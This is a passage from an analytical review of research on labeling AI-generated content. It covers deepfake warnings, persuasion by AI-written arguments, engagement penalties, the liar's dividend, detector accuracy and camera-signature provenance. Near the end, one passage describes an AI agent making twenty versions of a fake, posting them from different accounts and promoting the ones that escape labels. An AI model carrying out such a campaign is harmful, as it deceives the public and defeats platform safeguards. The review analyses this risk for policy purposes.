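|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Control, no audible confession | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

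Participants also rated Carter's guilt from −3 to +3. The average was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 among those who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who saw it with the specific warning. The specific warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's influence.

Some people who believed the warning were still influenced by the fake content. Of the 175 participants in the first experiment, 52 received the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used an AI-generated confession in which a vegan influencer admitted eating a burger. Half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still believed the confession.

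The main weakness of these experiments is that they use invented characters. People who see an invented official confess may treat the confession as a clue about the story, even if the video is fake within that story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this ambiguity, though they also point out that people readily judge characters in films. I expect it to inflate the effect, so the 47% figure shouldn't be applied directly to a fake of a well-known politician. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate study. Deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage.

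Giving viewers more reasons to doubt a deepfake may not help much either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes an experiment with a deepfake in which a supposed witness accuses someone else of a crime. Undermining the witness's credibility did not strengthen the warning.

Most viewers who recognised the deepfakes gave visual flaws as a reason, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. As fakes improve, they will have fewer flaws to confirm the warning, so labels might become less convincing as people need them more.

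### AI-written arguments

Labels also do little to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about four policy proposals. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels didn't significantly change that effect, how accurate people thought the messages were, or how willing they were to share them. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, according to the study's 2025 preprint, so disbelief can't explain the result.

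This result is less worrying than the deepfake one. A fake confession is worthless as evidence, so someone who knows it is fake should ignore it. But a good argument for a policy is just as good if a machine wrote it, and readers who judge it on its merits aren't making a mistake. It is a problem mainly for lawmakers who expect labels to protect voters from mass-produced propaganda. Readers can't learn from a label that one campaign has sent a thousand versions of the same argument, or that it has left out the facts on the other side.

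### Accurate content loses credibility too

Labeling headlines as AI-generated can make people doubt them even when they are true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of the label "False". Participants didn't think the two labels meant the same thing, but they took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

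That assumption matters for newspapers, which may use AI only to translate or shorten a reporter's work. The EU's exemption for text that an editor has checked therefore protects publishers from harm, but it leaves readers with less information.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the effect in a random national sample of 3,861 people, which represents the public better than volunteers from online panels do. An AI label on a text about a proposed policy lowered its perceived accuracy and readers' interest in the policy. It didn't change their support for the policy or make them more worried about misinformation in general.

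Labels on images have similar effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that people were less likely to believe true claims when the accompanying AI image was labeled.

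Some of this doubt is reasonable. An AI-generated picture of a flooded street, unlike a photograph, isn't evidence of a flood, so a reader who learns how the picture was made has one less reason to believe the claim. But it's a mistake to treat the label as evidence that no flood happened. The surveys can't easily separate the reasonable reaction from the mistaken one, because both lower the average rating. People are already more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news, according to a meta-analysis of 67 papers by Pfänder and Altay, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite.

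Wrong labels do more obvious damage. In the Carter experiment, a false deepfake warning cut the share of people who relied on the real confession from 90% to 66%. Even the general reminder lowered the average guilt rating for the real recording from 2.18 to 1.49, without making people significantly more likely to think it was a deepfake. A platform banner warning everyone about deepfakes could therefore weaken the effect of genuine evidence.

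A study in the science communication journal JCOM found that AI labels made false science posts seem more credible and true ones less credible, according to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* mentions one possible cause, the "machine heuristic", a habit of thinking of computers as neutral and objective. This can't be the whole explanation, because it should have made the true posts seem more credible too. Most other experiments found that labels reduced belief in false content or left it unchanged, so the JCOM result needs replication before anyone bases policy on it.

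### Whether unlabeled posts gain

The implied truth effect comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found that people then rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate. Pawelczyk and colleagues convert the results of the first experiment to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the warnings lowered belief in the marked headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in the others by 0.011, about a third as much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the implied truth effect persisted even when the researchers explained the labeling policy to participants.

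For AI labels, the results are mixed:

| Study | Material | Effect on unlabeled items |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | None found |
| *It Works When It Works* | Political images | Close to zero overall |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Political news posts | They seemed more authentic |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Instagram posts | They seemed slightly more authentic (+0.057 SD) |
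| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | News posts with images | False claims with human-made photos became more believable |

*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) may help reconcile some of these results. After people saw labeled AI images, they took the lack of a label on another AI image as a sign that a human had made it. But the labeled images also made them more suspicious in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Small differences in the mix of posts could make either effect stronger than the other.

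Pawelczyk and colleagues labeled three of the six AI images that each person in the label groups saw. Belief in the unlabeled posts rose by about 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect. Analyzed separately, the increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for AI images, and only the increase for photographs was statistically significant. The study was too small to establish that the two increases differ, but if labels mainly make people believe genuine photographs more, the effect is partly a benefit.

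A label lowers belief in a fake by 0.091 on the same scale, while belief in an unlabeled fake rises by 0.019. By a rough calculation, labels therefore reduce average belief in fakes if platforms label more than about 17% of them. At the 33% that *Drowning in AI Slop* found in August 2026, the average falls by only 0.017, compared with 0.091 if every fake had a label. The calculation assumes that the gain for unlabeled fakes is the same at every level of coverage, which is doubtful because people who rarely see a label may read nothing into its absence.

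It also leaves out deceptive posts with real photographs, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues included in their study. They showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU 24 posts each, with equal numbers of true and false claims and of AI-generated and human-made images. Labels helped slightly when false claims were illustrated with AI-generated images. People judged 84.9% of these claims correctly when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the groups that saw labels were worse at spotting false claims illustrated with real photographs, such as an old picture with a new caption.

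Overall, people with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with a score called *sensitivity*, which is zero for someone guessing and isn't affected by a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". It was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was barely statistically significant. People seemed to use the labels as a shortcut, treating "AI" as "false" and "no label" as "true", although the researchers had hoped that labels might prompt them to think harder about every post.

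In one group, two of every six posts were mislabeled. This group judged false claims with AI images less accurately than the group with correct labels. It also had fewer correct warnings to rely on, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing labels made those fakes more convincing than they would have been on a platform without labels.

### The penalty for disclosure

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) measures what creators lose when they disclose AI use. It examines responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory, and adds a series of online experiments. The final paper appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* puts the loss at 7% to 8% of likes.

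This is the best field evidence available because it measures what people did on a real platform. A before-and-after comparison can mislead if other things changed at the same time, such as the quality of AI videos or TikTok's recommendations. The experiments help to rule this out, since only the disclosure differed between the groups. Carney and colleagues attribute the loss to viewers feeling less personally connected to the creator, who they assume made less effort. The loss was smaller when creators signalled that they had worked hard.

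AI labels seem to reduce engagement most for emotional posts. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer showed people Instagram profiles with content labeled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Their 2026 paper, *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, covers two experiments with 325 and 371 participants. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports that both AI labels reduced people's emotional response and their willingness to like or share, especially for emotional posts. The result for "AI-enhanced" is awkward for regulators because creators who disclose using AI for one small improvement can lose engagement too.

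Before the 2024 US election, researchers at New York University tested labels on campaign advertisements and found that the labels hurt candidates who used AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). A campaign that follows labeling rules may therefore do worse than one that uses AI without disclosing it.

Other studies, by Gamage and colleagues and by Fussell, did not find that labels reduced engagement, and Wittenberg and colleagues found no significant effect for the label "AI-generated". In *This Video Was Made by AI*, Lau describes a study in which disclosure increased engagement with short videos but made them seem worse in quality. People may click on AI videos out of curiosity about how good they are, but this effect would probably fade as such videos became ordinary.

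There is little comparable field data from China, although its rules cover more people and more content than any others. Some researchers think even a vague notice on Douyin may lead people to skip a video before judging it. If so, the law's three levels of certainty would matter less than regulators hope, because a video only "suspected" of being AI-generated would lose viewers too. None of the experiments above compared those three wordings.

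The penalty exists even though most people say they want disclosure. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, cited by Sherlock Communications, 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. People may sincerely want to know and still like the content less once they do. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory and enforcing it, because honest creators lose out if their competitors can stay silent.

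### Why the results conflict

Many of the studies' disagreements come from asking people different questions. Sanderson and colleagues found that labels changed people's views about who had made a picture, but not about whether its message was true. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event had happened, and Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions on policy. Each question is less directly related to the information on the label than the one before, so a label can easily change people's answers to the first without changing their answers to the last.

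The kind of post also matters. Wittenberg and colleagues used misleading news images, which people might share out of anger or amusement, while the TikTok data includes many creators whose viewers care about the person behind the video. An AI label takes away more of the appeal of a personal video than of a shocking news picture. Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment also doesn't rule out a modest drop in liking, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the "AI-generated" label ran from −0.14 to +0.09 SD.

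In most experiments, people also have far more time to look at a post than they would in a feed, and they look because they have to answer questions about it. Someone on a phone may scroll past the label in a second, so the direct effects are probably smaller in real life. The effects of repeated exposure are harder to predict. Over months, people may learn that an AI label doesn't mean "false", or they may stop noticing it, and a ten-minute experiment can't show which. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* adds that ratings given afterwards can't show whether a label changed what people see or what they are willing to say.

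Some samples also include almost none of the older people who most need protection. The German participants had an average age of 31, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. The main experiments on wording date from 2023, when far fewer people had used an image generator.

### Which labels work best

For ordinary AI content, the evidence favours a short, neutral label that names AI, such as "AI-generated", and is visible without a click. This tells people how the content was made without implying deception. Platforms should avoid labelling harmless material "manipulated" or "deepfake".

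The label should also state what AI did. Without that information, Altay and Gilardi's participants assumed full automation, which "translated with AI" or "background changed with AI" would correct. Explaining why someone used AI may also help. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to an AI-generated news image when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it mentioned saving money or gave only a disclaimer. They still trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph.

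If a fact-checker has established that an AI image is deceptive, the label should say that the image is AI-generated and could mislead people. A label that said both had the largest effect on belief in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. The warning should be about the particular post, since general reminders about deepfakes also made people doubt a real recording.

Labeling genuine content as well is promising. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some headlines as "Verified", the implied truth effect disappeared, presumably because readers no longer took a missing warning as approval. YouTube's similar notice, "Captured with a camera", relies on C2PA records. But nobody seems to have tested whether such notices have the same effect alongside AI labels.

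Even the best label is too weak by itself against a fake confession or a cloned voice in the last days of an election campaign. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest combining labels with removal, reduced distribution or penalties for the account that posted the content. Only removal keeps new viewers from seeing a fake video. This matters because about half of the people in Clark and Lewandowsky's study who knew that the videos were fake relied on them anyway.

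## Whether labels help people agree on what is real

Two people can disagree completely about immigration and still agree that a video of a riot is genuine. For this, they must be able to tell genuine records from fabricated ones and accept the same ways of checking. People who can't tell the difference may all agree on something false, and a test that convinces one side can look like part of the deception to a side that doesn't accept it.

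Experiments on labels mostly measure what individuals believe about a few posts. No study appears to have tested whether a labeling law brings a population closer to agreement, so both sides of this debate rely on indirect evidence.

### The case for labels and the case against

The best argument for labeling is that people can check for a mark with a repeatable test instead of arguing about whether something looks real. In October 2026 a video on X appeared to show an officer helping a mother bear free her cub from a concrete highway barrier. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) traced the video to OpenAI's tools using the company's checking tool, which found a SynthID watermark. Someone who distrusts fact-checkers can run the same file through the same tool and should get the same answer.

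Labels can also help when experts can't tell whether a post is AI-generated. *Drowning in AI Slop* found no clear signs of AI in five labeled posts, even after spending a lot of time on each. Some of those labels may have been wrong, but if most were right, the platforms knew about AI use that experts couldn't see. Labels also don't have to persuade everyone. If reporters and courts can rely on them, they can reject some fakes before the public starts arguing about them.

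The strongest argument against labeling is that it relies on trust in the organizations behind the labels. A watermark result convinces only people who trust the company that runs the detector. Many platform labels don't come with a test that outsiders can repeat, so a viewer who thinks a platform favours the other party has no reason to accept its label. In China, someone who distrusts officials would have to accept a check that officials designed.

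Many disputes also involve genuine pictures with false captions, which AI labels would not flag. The day after the EU's rules took effect, Santos and Castellanos (2026) asked in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* whether Europe was "merely masking systemic risks with superficial labels".

Labels work well when someone already suspects a file and the file still has its mark, as with the bear video. They work less well in an ordinary feed, where most posts have no label and viewers have to guess what the lack of one means.

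### How often an unlabeled post is a deepfake

The 400 posts that the researchers found through risk keywords in August 2026 give a rough idea of how much viewers can infer from a missing label. They included 43 deepfakes, and platforms had labeled 14 of them. Without any labels, a post picked at random from the 400 would have had a 10.8% chance of being a deepfake.

Removing the 14 labeled deepfakes leaves 386 posts, 29 of them deepfakes, so an unlabeled post has a 7.5% chance of being one. The example assumes that platforms never mislabel a genuine post. It also counts the other 357 posts as unlabeled, although some were harmless AI content that may have had labels.

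In general, if p is the share of posts that are deepfakes and c is the coverage, the chance that an unlabeled post is a deepfake is:

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

| Coverage | If 10.8% of posts are deepfakes | If half of all posts are deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 10.8% | 50% |
| About one-third | 7.5% | 40% |
| 60% | 4.6% | 29% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

Labeling a third of deepfakes helps the people who see those labels but does little for everyone else. About one in 13 unlabeled posts is still a deepfake, so a missing label can't settle an argument about whether a video is real, though viewers may well act as if it does.

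The right-hand column shows why coverage has to keep rising as deepfakes become more common. If half of all posts were deepfakes, platforms would have to label about 92% of those deepfakes to keep unlabeled posts as reliable as they were in August 2026. Increases in coverage would also help more when coverage is already high. Going from no labels to one-third coverage lowers the chance that an unlabeled post is a deepfake by 10 percentage points, while going from 60% to 90% lowers it by about 20.

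The 7.5% figure is an average, and it is probably too low for this sample because the researchers counted only deepfakes with visible signs of AI. People who want to deceive are more likely to remove the marks, so the most harmful fakes are probably overrepresented among the unlabeled ones. But searches for words like "war" and "trump" probably turn up more deepfakes than an ordinary feed does.

Mistakes would quickly damage trust in the labels. If platforms wrongly labeled just 1% of the other 357 posts, those three or four posts would make up about a fifth of all labeled posts. A platform that labels more AI-generated posts by guessing more aggressively could therefore make a missing label better evidence that a post is not AI-generated, but a label weaker evidence that it is.

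### Blaming AI for genuine recordings

In September 2025 a video spread online showing someone throwing a black bag out of an upper window of the White House. President Trump told reporters that it was "probably AI-generated", according to Bennett (2025), and argued that the windows were heavy and sealed shut. He then added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." Newsday reported that hours before he spoke, the White House had seemed to confirm the video by telling news outlets that the person was a contractor.

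This is a simple example of the liar's dividend. Nothing serious depended on the bag, but someone could use the same excuse to dismiss a real recording of a bribe or a beating.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest test of whether the excuse works. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, more than 15,000 Americans read about or watched a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version, the politician said that nobody can know what is true these days, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

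When people had only read about the scandal, the false denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations (SD) compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Supporters of the other party also became somewhat more favourable. But when people had watched a video, the denials showed no significant benefit in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, the denial that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 SD.

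Those results are reassuring about video, but the experiments ended before most people could make a convincing fake video at home, and a denial may be easier to believe now. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a benefit from falsely denying a real video in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake.

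On a scale from 1 to 7, the politicians' leadership ratings were 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. People who read the false claim were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

The difference in ratings is misleadingly large, however, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. Comparing the lie with silence would have been a better test of its effect. In Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis, doubt about the video seems to explain only about a sixth of the difference. The rest may mostly reflect how much admitting the offence hurt the politician's ratings.

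A denial can also be useful without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander before the International Criminal Court who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. The judges may reject this claim, but the prosecution still needs time and expert witnesses to answer it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) calls the extra effort of establishing what happened an "epistemic tax".

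Some claims are too vague to check. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest but didn't say which images he meant, according to *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). He may have been right about some of them, but nobody could test the claim without knowing which ones, and people could apply it to any footage they disliked.

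### Whether labels make denial harder

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI labels reduce the liar's dividend, so we have to infer the answer from how the labels work.

If every generator marked its output and the marks always survived, an unmarked recording would be very hard to dismiss. At present, a politician can claim that the recording is a fake that lost its mark or came from a generator that never added one. Both happen often enough to be believable. Even a clean result from every detector wouldn't have proved that the White House video was genuine. The best evidence was the statement from White House staff.

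Labels can also help people who want to dismiss genuine evidence. A wrong label would be as useful to them as a forged watermark. The EU's Digital Services Act suggests that platforms give users an easy way to indicate that content is synthetic. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* warns that people may misuse deepfake allegations strategically. For example, a politician's supporters could report an embarrassing video in large numbers, then cite any notice the platform added as proof that the video was fake. Platforms can reduce this risk by never labeling content based on user reports alone.

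Signed records of genuine recordings are a more direct defence. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows in a model of the liar's dividend that as more genuine recordings carry a signature, the unsigned ones lose credibility.

Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 political recordings are fake and none are signed. A detector catches 70% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine recordings. It clears 760 genuine recordings and 60 fakes, so a recording it clears has a 93% chance of being genuine. Now suppose 90% of the genuine recordings are signed. That leaves 80 unsigned genuine recordings, and the detector clears 76 of them and the same 60 fakes. An unsigned recording it clears now has only a 56% chance of being genuine, although neither the recording nor the detector has changed.

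In the model, this is an incentive to sign. That makes sense for a television station, but a witness whose phone can't sign anything just loses credibility.

In a further experiment, fact-checking eliminated the politician's gain from false claims of misinformation. This suggests that a specific, credible finding about one recording can defeat a denial. AI labels can't provide such a finding for a genuine video, because a genuine video should have no AI label.

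### What better AI changes

People are poor at recognising AI video by eye. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 18 real clips and 18 made with three AI methods to 87 people. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested silent five-second clips of a single person speaking. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three people judged each of almost 18,000 videos of crises.

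| Study | AI videos recognised | Real videos recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% on average, but 43% for clips made from text alone | 64% |
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60.3% | 71.9% |

People failed to recognise between 24% and 36% of the genuine footage as real (right-hand column), so a politician who denies a real video is often addressing viewers who already doubt it. The quality of the generator also affects how well people recognise AI-generated videos. In the crisis study, they recognised 68.6% of those from openly available generators but only 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones.

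Many classifiers also do badly on new material. Shykula and colleagues tested how often nine classifiers gave a fake video a more suspicious score than a real one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers were right 76% to 94% of the time on an older collection of deepfakes, but only 44% to 70% on the new one. All nine were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so this doesn't show that a classifier with better training would fail.

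*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on the output of a single generator was 95% to 98% accurate on images collected online. But *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) argues that such collections contain too few of the difficult fakes that circulate. On its own harder set, ten image classifiers had detection rates for AI images 21 to 70 percentage points lower than on earlier tests.

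Even if a classifier were right 95% of the time on the sample of 400 posts above, almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. It would flag 41 of the 43 deepfakes, along with 18 posts that were not deepfakes.

Better AI can help detection by comparing pictures with known events. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, general-purpose models did better on average than the specialised classifiers, although they caught only about half of the AI images. One of them, Kimi, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire partly because the sign had survived the fire. GPT accepted the same picture because the lighting and terrain looked right. Such comparisons will still work when a picture has no visual flaws, but they can't help with an event that nobody else has recorded.

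Added marks don't depend on flaws either. A detector can read a watermark in a perfect video as easily as in a clumsy one, because it looks for a signal the generator put there. As fakes improve, marks become more useful compared with classifiers and people judging by eye. But they don't become harder to remove, and better editing and rewriting tools may make removal easier.

Another problem arises when almost everything involves AI. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, 50 of them deceptive deepfakes, and the platform labels every use of AI. If 100 posts involve AI, half of the labeled posts are deceptive. If 800 do, because phones and editing apps routinely use AI, only one labeled post in 16 is deceptive. Viewers then have good reason to ignore the labels, even though they are all accurate.

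Anja Bechmann and nine colleagues addressed this situation in a 2026 brief for Denmark's national centre for AI in society, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content when AI is the Norm*. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites the brief among studies that question how well labels work, along with findings that labels can lower belief in true claims. Bechmann chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, according to Aarhus University, and two of her co-authors also helped draft the Code. Some doubts about labeling therefore come from people who worked on the rules.

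AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has also warned that labels that only mark content as AI-generated can confuse people. The EU's separate icons for "generated" and "modified" content help a little, but neither shows whether AI changed anything that matters to the content's claim.

AI agents can carry out long tasks without supervision, so one agent can make 20 versions of a fake, post them from different accounts, see which ones get a label and promote the rest. If a platform labels each version with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one escapes is 88%. The platform can therefore label about 90% of fake posts while most false stories still reach people without a label. To prevent this, platforms would need to recognise different versions of the same video and label all of them. Agents could also help by checking marks and looking for other sources,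 but only if honest users run them.

### Proving what is genuine

The main alternative is to leave fakes unmarked and give genuine recordings proof of their origin. Its main advantage is that the person holding the file usually wants to keep the proof. A reporter who films a minister taking a bribe has good reason to preserve the camera's signature, whereas someone who makes a deepfake of the minister would want to remove its AI mark. Authentication also doesn't require every AI developer to cooperate, because cameras can sign files even if some open models don't mark their output.

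A signature still can't show that the scene was real, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) also points out. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore recommends letting people inspect and challenge the claims in a record instead of reducing them to a badge. This would also help with the second requirement for agreement, because sceptics could examine the evidence themselves rather than rely on a platform's judgment.

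*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) proposes a way to authenticate pictures that have no signature. A generator tries to recreate the picture, and software compares the two. If the copy is poor, the original is likely to be authentic. If the copy is very close, the method withholds its certificate, because someone could plausibly claim that a generator had made the original. This caution is sensible because a wrong verdict would add to the liar's dividend. But as generators get better at copying real photographs, the method will presumably certify fewer of them.

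*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) describes how some platforms have begun to distinguish human-made content from AI output. Proof of origin seems excessive for holiday pictures and jokes. It makes more sense for news footage, official statements and recordings that might end up in court, because someone is likely to have a reason to deny them.

Lacking a signature would also do the most harm in those cases. California's rule for cameras and phones applies only to devices produced from 2028, and people will keep using older ones for years, especially where new phones are expensive. Photographs in existing archives have no signature unless they were taken with one of a few recent camera models. Leakers and protesters may also have to remove the signed record from a file to stay anonymous. If courts and newsrooms came to expect signatures, a government with modern cameras could find it easier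 to prove its version of events than the people it had mistreated would.

People should keep accepting proof other than signatures. Two unsigned videos of the same beating, filmed from different angles by people who don't know each other, can be stronger evidence than one signed file. Investigators can compare the buildings, the weather and the injuries, and interview the witnesses. This is slow and won't work for every clip in a feed, but it doesn't require witnesses to own a phone that can sign video.
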